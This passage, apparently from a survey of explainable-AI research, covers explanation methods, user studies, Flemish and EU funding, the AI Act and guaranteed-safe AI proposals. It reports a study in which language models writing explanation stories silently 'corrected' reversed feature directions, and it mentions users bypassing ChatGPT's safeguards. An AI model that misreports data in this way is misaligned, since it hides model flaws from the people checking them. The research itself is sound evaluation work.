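For the artificial notes, Sushil and colleagues compared the words that had determined the label with those given the highest importance scores. About half of the words matched for the network with the best match, which was 92.0% accurate, but only 35% matched for one that was 95.5% accurate. The scores may be wrong, or the more accurate network may have found other clues, so knowing the rule behind the labels doesn't reveal which rule the network learned.

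### Rewriting restaurant reviews

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by measuring what the model does. The team, from the Technion in Israel, Stanford and Ghent, paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews so that only one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) changed. One of their simplified examples praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, who becomes friendly in the rewritten version.

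The effect of service on a classifier is then the difference between its outputs for the two texts. If the classifier gives "five stars" a probability of 0.2 for the original text and 0.7 for the rewritten text, the effect on that output is +0.5. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the rewritten text.

The collection grew from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and raised the ratings from BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT seems to have given service more weight than people did.

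Abraham and colleagues tested several published methods against a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction of the effect | Size of the effect | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Another real review (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
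| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

S-Learner, which did best overall, fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects. TCAV finds a vector in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to changes along that vector. TCAV got the direction of the effect right no more often than chance. ConceptSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did worse than chance on two of the three measures.

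The comparison was uneven because the baseline and S-Learner were given the direction of the aspect's change, while the other four methods were not. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing an aspect. The "true" effects are also somewhat noisy. In 176 cases, two rewrites had the same starting text and the same goal, and people's ratings of them mostly differed by no more than one star, which is about the average effect of improving the service.

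### A second network that answers "what if"

The methods in this contest had not learned from the rewritten reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used those reviews to train a second network, the proxy. For an ordinary review, the proxy learns to give the same output as the original model. When a code such as "food: good" is added to the review, the proxy learns to give the original model's output for the rewritten version.

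Another version of the proxy reserves some of its internal numbers for each aspect. To simulate good food, it replaces the numbers reserved for food with those from a different review that praises the food. It receives no other information about the change, so training forces it to store what matters about food in those numbers. The researchers can then trace which words affect the output through them. In one review, "loud" mattered most for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" for service, although "delicious" also wrongly counted towards service.

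For BERT, both kinds of proxy reduced the combined error from 0.74, the best earlier result, to 0.45. S-Learner hardly improved when it received the same rewritten reviews, so extra data alone does not explain this reduction. Data quality mattered too; when the researchers replaced the rewritten reviews with existing ones that had the right aspects, the error of the first kind of proxy rose to 0.63.

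The proxies classified reviews about as accurately as the original models, so Wu and colleagues suggest using them as replacements. A user could then check what a proxy would have predicted if the food had been better. But the proxy is still a neural network, and that check does not show how it reached either prediction.

They also tried a method that needs no proxy. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, rewrote each review, and the original classifier then processed the new text. When GPT-3 had human rewrites as examples, this worked almost as well as the best proxy. Current language models write far better than GPT-3, so this is probably the more practical method today. It also works when outsiders can use the classifier but not inspect it, whereas each proxy started as a copy of the classifier's weights. Someone still has to check that each rewrite changes only the intended aspect.

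### Shapley values and the meaning of "removing" a feature

Most feature attribution methods estimate what would happen if parts of the input were missing. Shapley values do this by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output. Suppose a model scores the phrase "not bad" and its parts as follows:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
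| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | 1 |

If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −1. If it is added to "bad", it raises the score from −3 to 1, a change of +4. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 1.5. "Bad" changes the score by −3 if added first and by +2 if added to "not", so its Shapley value is −0.5. The two values add up to 1, the score of the whole phrase.

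Only Shapley values satisfy a certain set of fairness conditions, or axioms. For example, the values must add up to the total, and a feature that always contributes the same amount must receive exactly that amount. The axioms alone are not enough reason to trust the values, because the values depend on the table, and the table depends on what "removing" a word means. If the method replaces "not" with typical words instead of deleting it, "bad" might score −4 on its own. The Shapley values would then be 2 and −1, which differ from the first pair but satisfy the same axioms.

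Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, put this into a general formula. The two Ghent researchers write the attribution of a feature or group of features *S* as

*m*(*f*, *S*)(*x*) = Σ α(*S*, *T*) · Φ(*P*_*T*(*f*))(*x*), added up over all groups of features *T*

Here, *P*_*T*(*f*) is the model *f* with the features in *T* removed, Φ selects the behaviour to explain, such as the output for one input or the error on a whole dataset, and the α are weights. The behaviour, the way of removing features and the weights therefore fully define a method. They list 26 published methods that fit this description, and show that each one can be treated as a way of dividing a payoff among players, even if its inventors didn't have game theory in mind.

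The formula also covers methods that score groups of features. One of them, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives −1 to "not", −3 to "bad" and +5 to the combination. This describes the phrase better than the separate word scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which don't show that the words mean something different together. But the number of groups grows quickly with the length of the text.

### Tests that disagree with each other

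Before developing this theory, the Ghent group tried to find out which methods work best in practice. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, tested 14 methods on eight image collections, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Their measures of quality included these:

- **Deletion** covers the pixels with the highest scores first. If the scores are right, the model's output for its predicted class should fall quickly.
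- **Sensitivity-n** covers random groups of pixels and compares the drop in output with the sum of their scores.
- **Impact Coverage** adds a patch designed to fool the model, and checks whether the highest scores fall inside the patch.

Most of these measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a method could do well on one and badly on another. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which highlight whole regions, did better than methods that score fine detail on some measures and worse on others. Changing how pixels were covered usually affected the results less than changing the measure.

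The results also depended on the images. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity for an image with its activity for a reference image. DeepSHAP averages this comparison over many reference images to approximate Shapley values, which takes much more computation. By most measures, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but DeepLIFT usually did better on handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare the methods on their own data.

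A deeper problem is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may fall because of the damage itself. One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on damaged images, but Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model may use other parts of the image, in which case the test would no longer evaluate the original model. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that even the shape of the removed area can reveal information about the image. Their test corrects for this without retraining.

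More recent advice focuses less on finding one best method. The July 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still lists insertion and deletion tests as standard for images, but it adds a checklist of assumptions that researchers should report, including what they count as a feature and which reference input they use, if any. Scores for pixels, words and parts of words can't be compared directly without a stated way to convert between them.

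### Bias scores and probes

Measures of bias inside language models have a similar problem. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), a study from KU Leuven and Antwerp, compared many of them. One kind asks the model to fill a gap in a sentence. For the first word of "… is a doctor", BERT gave "He" a probability of 0.615. This may be partly because "he" is a common word, so some measures correct for how likely each pronoun is in general. Another kind measures how close the model's internal numbers for men's and women's names are to those for words about careers or family.

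Delobelle and colleagues found that many measures were incompatible. The results depended heavily on the sentence templates, word lists and choice of internal numbers. They recommend avoiding measures based on internal numbers and testing the finished application instead, for example by checking whether a system that predicts occupations from biographies is equally accurate for men and women. They mainly studied BERT-type models, which fill gaps in a text, but the advice to test behaviour applies equally to current chatbots.

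Researchers can find out what information a model contains by probing it, which means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the numbers in one layer of the network. In *Pixology*, a study led from KU Leuven, Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024) probed PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image and can therefore handle almost any script. Its lower layers mostly contained superficial visual features, while grammar and meaning appeared gradually in the higher ones. The large gap between its visual and linguistic abilities may help to explain why PIXEL usually does no better than BERT-like models trained on a single language.

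However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and Wu and colleagues point out that the model may not use it. To test whether PIXEL relies on the grammatical information in its higher layers, researchers would have to change the internal numbers that encode it and see whether the output changes.

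## What people do with explanations: user studies

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. A user study can measure whether that person understands the system. A guard who understands the burglar alarm, for example, can say what would have kept it silent. A study can also measure whether his trust is appropriate, meaning that he relies on the alarm when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes him trust it more in both cases does some harm. Whether he makes better decisions has to be measured separately.

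Many studies measure whether people like an explanation, as the sudoku study of MACHOP did, because a short questionnaire is enough for that. But people can like an explanation they misunderstand. In 2021, Katrien Verbert's group at KU Leuven compared visual and textual explanations for lay users and experts. Lay users misread certain complex explanations and could still prefer them to simpler ones, according to *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023).

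One study used an app for people with chronic muscle and joint pain. When a user describes a flare-up, the app might recommend a mindfulness exercise. A chart shows how much each theme in the user's description contributed to the recommendation, and a text explains one theme, such as the effect of negative emotions on pain. The 262 participants first saw either the chart or the text, then both.

Participants strongly preferred the combination, but in the 2023 paper they rated it higher only on usefulness. The journal version, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), also has 262 participants but reports significant increases in trust, transparency, persuasiveness, usefulness and satisfaction. The two papers seem to describe the same experiment, so the results probably differ because of the analysis. Participants also always saw the combination second,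 when they already knew the app. All these measures are users' own ratings, so they don't show whether anyone understood the recommendations better.

### Explanations with no content

Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) used a placebo explanation as a control in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*. They randomly divided 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 into three groups on a website that recommends mathematics exercises. One group saw a real explanation, with the number of attempts the pupil would probably need and a chart of how many attempts other pupils had needed. The second saw the placebo, which was only a statement that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The third saw no explanation.

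After five exercises, the pupils answered questions about trust. The table gives the probability that a random pupil with a real explanation scored higher than a random pupil from another group, where 50% means no difference:

| Measure | Compared with no explanation | Compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | 84% | 71% |
| Perceived competence of the website | 72% | 74% |
| Combined trust score | 76% | 77% |
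| Single question about trust | 63% | 33% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but real explanations did not significantly raise trust when pupils were asked about it in a single question. Ooge and colleagues conclude that trust is too complex to capture with one question. But their combined score includes perceived transparency, which hardly correlated with the answers to that question. Part of the increase in the combined score may therefore reflect only that pupils noticed they had received an explanation.

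Pupils without an explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those in either other group, so even an empty sentence seems to have influenced behaviour. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study from Munich with 30 participants, tested placebos in a nutrition app. According to Ooge and colleagues, those placebos produced about as much trust as real explanations. Both studies are too small to be conclusive, but they give good reason to include a placebo group, because a comparison with no explanation can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all.

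### Health workers and diabetes models

Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) tested a dashboard that predicts a patient's risk of diabetes in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*. One panel compares the patient's values with recommended ranges and with other patients. Others show SHAP-based risk factors and recommendations from the counterfactual algorithm DiCE. After interviews with 11 health workers about an early version, 45 health workers and 51 diabetes patients answered questions using the finished one:

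| Task | Health workers correct | Patients correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest ways to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the system predicts a high or low risk | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with others | 73% | 65% |

These are better measures than ratings, and the researchers also asked for reasons. Every health worker suggested a suitable action, but 31% of them and 43% of the patients did not sufficiently justify the action they suggested.

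It is less clear whether the participants understood the model. Both groups found the panel with the patient's values the most useful for deciding what to do, but that panel does not show which values most influenced the model's prediction. In the interviews, health workers explained a high predicted risk by pointing to values outside the recommended range, such as high blood sugar, which a nurse could do without any model. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations improved anyone's answers.

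In a later study, *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked health workers to improve a diabetes model by correcting its training data. They could remove implausible values or exclude a measurement, then retrain the model and see its new accuracy. One group of 25 saw explanations of the data, such as warnings about extreme values. A second group of 27 saw explanations of the model, namely feature importance and a list of if-then rules that approximated its behaviour. A third group of 18 saw both.

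The group with both kinds of explanation achieved significantly higher accuracy than either of the other groups, and 16 of its 18 members improved the model. This group also found the task more demanding. The three groups did not differ significantly on a test of understanding or in their ratings of understanding and trust. More explanations can therefore help people do better at a task without measurably improving their understanding of the system.

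Some of the gains in accuracy may be luck, because participants could try several corrections and keep the one with the highest score. The researchers also excluded 22 of the original 92 participants for not finishing the tasks or the questionnaire. If the groups started out equal in size, the one with both kinds of explanation lost about 13 people and the others about four and six. Those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

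*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compares manual and automated corrections in two groups of 37, a comparison missing from the earlier EXMOS study. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), 35 health workers tried a tool for correcting the poor representation of some patients in the data. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) adds an AI agent to counterfactual explanations for non-experts.

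Samples of this size are normal in the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and only eight of the studies it covers drew on patients' personal experience. The Leuven participants were mostly under 30 (63 of the 70 in EXMOS's main experiment and 60 of the 74 in the 2025 comparison). Participants in EXMOS had 15 minutes for the main task. Trust reported after so short a time may not last once people use the model at work and see it make mistakes.

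### Stories written by a language model

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues at Antwerp used GPT-4 to turn technical explanations into short stories. For a loan decision, they gave GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction, whether it was correct, and a table of the applicant's values with their SHAP scores. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, based on the most important features and ending with a summary.

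For images, the story starts from a counterfactual. In one example, a classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile but changed its answer when a cloud was blurred. GPT-4's story was that the cloud might resemble a missile's launch trail. Blurring the cloud showed that it affected the classifier, but the resemblance is speculation.

In the first of four surveys, 82 lay people wrote their own explanations of such mistakes and then read GPT-4's. About 75% found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own. So did 67% even when GPT-4 received no counterfactual and therefore had no information about what had changed the classifier's answer.

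The next two surveys covered stories based on SHAP. Lay people found them convincing in 93% of cases and data scientists in 78%. Of the 36 data scientists, 83% would use the stories to inform a general audience, but only 39% felt that the stories made them more confident in their understanding. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

The fourth survey is the most informative, because it tested 68 lay people on loan decisions. Each answered four kinds of question, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart:

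| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (same answer as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, so the stories raised accuracy as well as confidence. This is evidence against the worry that they only sound good. But the largest gain was on the question that suits the stories best, since every story ends with a summary. The second question is a better test of understanding, and the stories raised accuracy on it by 16 points. The last question measures agreement with the model, not whether the decision was good, and the stories had no effect on that agreement.

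In this survey, 72% of participants preferred the stories for speed, but on average they took about 11% longer to answer with a story than with a chart.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) states that the stories substantially improve comprehension and preference among both lay users and domain experts. This claim goes further than the surveys, which tested comprehension only among lay people and did not target domain experts such as loan officers.

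### When the story corrects the explanation

None of the four surveys checked whether readers would notice a false story. Martens and colleagues print an example that would have made a good test. It describes a rejected applicant as living in "their own house", although he rents, according to the table above it.

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) presents an automatic check for such errors. A second language model reads the story and lists each feature it mentions, with its rank, its value and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A program then compares this list with the SHAP table. The check flagged all 60 stories based on scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct stories written by people.

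Four language models from 2024 got the direction of a feature's effect right at least 96% of the time, about as often as human writers. They made more mistakes about the features' order of importance. The researchers then reversed the order and all the directions in the tables, so that a table might show that scoring goals had reduced a football team's chance of winning the "man of the match" award. The models should have kept the reversed directions, because their task was to report what the table contained. Instead, they restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of the features, depending on the model, compared with the roughly 4% that ordinary errors would account for.

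This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find flaws in a classifier. An explanation is especially valuable when it shows that the classifier has learned something absurd, but that is also when the language model seems most likely to replace the absurd finding with something sensible. Newer language models may do this less often. Even a perfect score on this check would show only that the story matches the SHAP table, which may misrepresent the classifier.

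Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested the effect of text on reliance more directly by showing 85 healthcare practitioners an AI system's advice on chest X-rays, explained by a heat map, a text or both. Text explanations led practitioners to rely too much on the advice, and adding the heat map reduced this overreliance. The better comprehension found in the Antwerp survey therefore doesn't rule out misplaced trust in a hospital.

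### Has anyone tested neurosymbolic models on people?

None of these Leuven and Antwerp studies had participants use the rules or concepts of a neurosymbolic model. The claim that such models are easier for people to understand is therefore based on argument rather than user testing.

Some of the studies come close to testing neurosymbolic explanations with users. The pain app uses rules based on the knowledge of six ergonomists and a physiotherapy researcher, but it contains no neural network that recognises concepts, and users saw charts and texts instead of the rules. In EXMOS, the group that saw if-then rules and feature importance without explanations of the data had the lowest success rate, with 46% of its manual corrections improving the model, compared with 64% for the group that saw explanations of the data and 75% for the group that saw both. The effect of the rules alone is unknown,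 because they came from a post-hoc method and were shown with feature importance.

Elsewhere, Lise Getoor of UC Santa Cruz and her colleagues surveyed users of a recommender system built on a probabilistic programming language. They asked which explanations people preferred, but not how well people understood them. There is also little evidence on explanations of Bayesian networks, which likewise calculate probabilities from an explicit structure. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) names only two earlier works on explaining these networks that included quantitative user studies. One tested a plain-language version of the most probable explanation, which ProbLog can also compute, among other formats.

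Researchers could test this directly by giving one group a neurosymbolic model and another a purely neural model with post-hoc explanations, then asking each group to predict its model's answers and find the model's mistakes. Some of the concepts should be misleading, like the "red light" output that responds to pedestrians. Readable rules might help people notice the problem, or they might make a false reason more convincing, as a fluent story can.

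## Flemish funding and European research networks

The Flemish government, the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO) and the European Union provide most of the funding for this research. Their documents show what they intended to fund and how much research capacity they paid for, but not whether the methods work.

### The Flemish AI plan

In May 2019 the Flemish government decided to spend €32 million a year on AI, on top of FWO's grants, according to its Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI). *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, an evaluation of the government's AI plan that van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023) wrote for the government, describes the plan's overall aim as getting companies to digitalise and adopt AI.

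EWI's *The three parts more in detail* gives this division of the yearly budget:

| Purpose | Euros per year |
|---|---|
| Basic research | 12 million |
| Use of AI by companies | 15 million |
| Education and training | 3 million |
| Public awareness | about 1.1 million |
| Ethical, legal and social questions | 0.75 million |

Only the first row is for basic research. The Flemish Government's *Speurgids 2025* (2025) puts total Flemish public funding for research and development at €2.333 billion, so €12 million is about 0.5% of it.

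The money in the last row funds the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, which advises the government, surveys citizens' trust in AI and writes guidelines for companies, such as how to avoid systematically disadvantaging a group of people. The money for companies goes through VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and enterprise, which provides coaching and subsidies and funds joint projects with research organisations.

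### What the research programme asked for

The research money funds the Flanders AI Research Program (Onderzoeksprogramma Artificiële Intelligentie Vlaanderen), which imec coordinates. In the first phase, its partners were the five Flemish universities, the four strategic research centres (imec, VIB, VITO and Flanders Make) and Sirris, a technology centre for industry. They worked on four challenges:

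- making complex decisions by combining learning from data with reasoning from knowledge
- running AI on local devices with little energy
- getting several AI systems to carry out a task together
- making AI that collaborates smoothly with people

The first challenge is close to a definition of neurosymbolic AI, and the fourth suits the user studies of Verbert's group. The programme also had to produce demonstrators for hospitals, factories and public services, so these topics were part of a much wider effort.

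Between 2019 and 2023 the programme received about €55 million and spent 73% of it on staff. EWI counts about 150 PhD students, 100 other researchers and 90 professors among the participants. At €12 million a year, the staff share is about €26,000 per person, so other funders must have paid much of their salaries.

This makes it hard to tell which results came from the programme. Its indicators included publications, doctorates, patents, spin-off companies and outside funding. Van der Graaf and colleagues object that counting every doctorate or paper from a participating group doesn't measure what the programme achieved. Only one indicator, the number of organisations in publicly funded AI projects, had a target. The programme aimed to raise it from 200 to 300 in four years, and the number easily reached that level.

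An expert panel provided the closest thing to a judgement of the science, since none of these indicators measures whether an explanation is faithful or a proof covers a useful property. Van der Graaf and colleagues report that the research was of high and often internationally leading quality, and the panel thought joint funding had achieved more than separate grants would have. It found some of the software very influential, but some was little more than a code repository. These judgements apply to the programme as a whole, and the analysis of its research output stops at the end of 2021.

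For every euro of subsidy, the groups raised €2.50 from other sources in 2020 and €3.40 in 2022, though relatively little of it was private. VLAIO reached several thousand companies, but a survey found hardly any change in their use of AI between 2021 and 2022. One year is too short to expect much, and van der Graaf and colleagues conclude that the plan's economic effect is unproven. They also point out that an aim such as "giving an impulse" is easy to meet.

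### The current phase and the 2026 budget

The second phase runs from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2028. The University of Antwerp's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)* lists more than 300 researchers and eleven partners, now including the agricultural research institute ILVO. The application areas are health, industry, planet and energy, and society.

The expert panel agreed with the consortium's request for a larger budget and suggested another 10%, partly to hire seven software engineers to maintain the researchers' code. This would help with a common problem in the field, where a method may exist only as the software behind one paper. An OECD database entry, *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), still lists the original €12 million a year for research.

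Van der Graaf and colleagues also advised the government to promise funding for all five years but to make funding for the last two depend on a review in the third year. If the government followed that advice, the review was due in 2026.

The Flemish Government's *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap, Innovatie en Industrie* announces savings of more than €77 million for 2026. These include ending a growth subsidy for small companies, one of the schemes that the evaluation had found underused, and slowing spending on several other schemes, including BOF, which universities use to fund research of their own choice. The AI research programme isn't named in the summary of savings, which is weak evidence that it escaped a direct cut. A smaller BOF could still affect the same research groups.

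Two larger agreements expire at the end of 2026. One gives imec €160 million this year, part of which pays for basic research in its university groups, and the other gives VIB €89 million. IDLab, the Augment group and Saeys's lab each have ties to one of these centres, so the agreements for 2027–2031 may matter more to them than the AI plan does.

The government also planned to renew its agreement with the Knowledge Centre (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) in 2026, and to give researchers and companies access to new European AI computing facilities through an "AI Factory Antenna". In December, the centre published *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, a review of three sessions it had held at the forum.

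### Grants behind the main methods

The largest grant for neurosymbolic work at Leuven is probably De Raedt's advanced grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers based on their own proposals. He won it in April 2024 for DeepLog. KU Leuven (2024) says such grants last five years and are usually worth up to €2.5 million.

According to CORDIS's *Foundations of neurosymbolic AI for learning and reasoning*, he promised to identify the building blocks that neurosymbolic systems share, develop a common theory for them and release open-source software that can run many such systems. He argued that the field needed foundations more than another contest for the best score on the latest benchmark.

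The group has since published a general definition and working software, though it has yet to demonstrate the software's full generality. The ERC grant paid for a way to combine learning and reasoning, and its summary doesn't mention interpretability or verification.

NeSySCALE, a much smaller project centred on interpretability, is a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship for one postdoctoral researcher under Marra and De Raedt. According to CORDIS's *Beyond the black box*, its method will search through the possible worlds step by step and guarantee a limit on the error if the search stops early. This plan closely resembles the Grenoble algorithm DPNL. The stated aim is "trustworthy AI in domains where standard neural networks are currently unsuitable", such as healthcare, but a limit on the approximation error does not protect against a network that misreads a patient's data.

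Other grants also contributed to the methods. CORDIS lists the grammar-based language DeepStochLog under an earlier ERC grant, *Synthesising Inductive Data Models*, and *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (2025) under the current one, *Deep Probabilistic Logics*. It also lists a 2024 Leuven paper on scaling up neural probabilistic logic under a further EU project. Guns and Bogaerts hold ERC grants for their work on constraint solvers. Long-term European funding has therefore supported several lines of research that a company would have had little reason to fund at the start.

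FWO funds doctoral students and projects, including one called "Neurosymbolic AI and Constraint Learning". Its strategic basic research scheme supports work that might later have economic or social uses. The scheme's 2026 budget covers 195 new doctoral fellowships and about 20 projects. The projects share €44.9 million, or roughly €2 million each. Applicants from all sciences compete for this money, so the total does not show how much goes to AI.

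VeriLearn, a project under Excellence of Science, studied how to verify systems that learn, an aim it shares with the United Kingdom's Safeguarded AI programme. Excellence of Science is a joint programme of FWO and its French-speaking counterpart for teams from both sides of Belgium's language border. The project's website includes the paper on probabilistic logic shields by Yang and colleagues. The paper's safety proof applies to the shield, not the trained network, which shows how broadly researchers can interpret "verification".

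### European networks

Networks mostly pay for contact between researchers. TAILOR (Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization) was the closest to the Leuven work. It started in 2020 with EU funding, and Linköping University in Sweden coordinated it. KU Leuven describes an EU-funded project with the same three parts, in which "reasoning" includes statistical relational learning and inductive programming, and "optimization" includes constraint programming. That description is broad enough that researchers on ProbLog, rule learning and constraint solvers could all take part without changing their subject.

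CLAIRE and ELLIS, which both began in 2018, are older and more general. CLAIRE is a confederation of laboratories from all branches of AI, whereas ELLIS grew out of machine learning. ELLIS runs a doctoral programme in which students have supervisors in two countries, and it says its main purpose is to connect leading researchers and train new ones.

Its website lists *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025), a paper on more efficient proofs in stochastic logic programs. Marra and De Raedt co-wrote it with colleagues including Marco Gori and Michelangelo Diligenti of Siena. Marra had worked with Italian researchers before, so the paper might well have appeared without ELLIS. It still suggests that the Leuven group is better connected abroad than the Flemish programme as a whole, in which van der Graaf and colleagues found little international co-authorship.

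De Raedt is also a guest professor at Örebro University in Sweden, which the shielding paper lists as his second affiliation. He holds the post under WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, which a private Swedish foundation largely funds. The post links the group to robotics researchers and to a source of funding outside Flemish and EU budgets.

The newest European initiative is RAISE, a planned virtual institute that would pool researchers, computing power, data and funding for using AI in scientific research. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site, the EU has set aside €108 million for a pilot in 2026–27. Groups that study explanation and verification will therefore have to show that scientists need their methods.

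### How "trustworthy" became a funding term

In April 2019, a month before the Flemish decision, a European Commission expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines' seven requirements included transparency, which covered the ability to explain a system's decisions. The word "trustworthy" soon appeared in the titles and aims of EU projects such as TAILOR and NeSySCALE.

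Flanders at first kept ethics mostly separate from research, in the Knowledge Centre. The second phase of the research programme added "Responsible AI" as a theme across all its work. Van der Graaf and colleagues welcomed this as a response to public concern, but also found that there was little systematic contact between the research, company and ethics parts of the plan.

Researchers on explanation and logic could present their existing work as an answer to the new demand, but "trustworthy" is a loose term. In September 2026, FWO's research network on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the links between them, helped to organise an event in Ghent. The keynote summary in the event's programme, Trustflows' *Trust Triggers 2*, credits symbolic methods with "explicit reasoning, explainability". One talk was about combining language models with knowledge graphs to make searches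 of a broadcaster's archive more trustworthy. A search tool that cites its sources and a classifier with a proof of robustness may both count as trustworthy, although they need different tests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act turns part of this language into law. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and act on it properly. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so it covers the kind of loan decision used as an example in the Antwerp papers.

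These duties are not yet in force. The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *brAInfood* of August 2026 gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which also include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. AI in machinery has to meet only the safety rules of its own sector. Until the rules apply, banks and hospitals are under less legal pressure to adopt the methods that Flemish groups have developed, and researchers have more time to test them on people.

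Another change may help with testing for bias. Providers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to detect and reduce bias, if this is strictly necessary and they take suitable precautions. An auditor needs such data to test whether changing someone's recorded ethnic origin would change a decision.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify an explanation method or how faithful an explanation must be. A bank could try to meet Article 86 with a counterfactual, a SHAP chart or a rule from a neurosymbolic model. Unless regulators or courts set stricter standards, it could also choose, from several true explanations, the one that makes it look best. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and, where appropriate, protected against adversarial examples, but it doesn't require formal proof. Neurosymbolic models therefore get no legal advantage just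 because they contain rules.

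## Neurosymbolic designs in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI safety researchers think the most powerful AI systems should need formal guarantees, which the EU AI Act does not require. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to show in advance, with numbers, how safe such systems are. It points out that ChatGPT went through months of testing, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

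Their paper is a research agenda whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An agenda can show how the parts of a plan would fit together and what the obstacles are, but not that anyone can build the parts. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch what the parts would have to contain for each of eight example applications, which range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, but they report no experiments.

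### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, a system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

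The world model is necessary because most proofs about neural networks concern only inputs and outputs. The proofs for the dashcam images, for example, covered the outputs for braking and accelerating, not whether the car would hit anyone.

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because people can't always put a single number on their uncertainty. For example, engineers might know only that braking on a wet road makes a car skid with a probability between 0.1% and 0.5%. The guarantee has to hold for every value in that range, so the verifier must assume 0.5%. An ordinary ProbLog program, by contrast, gives each fact exactly one probability.

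Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Examples of lower levels | Examples of middle levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
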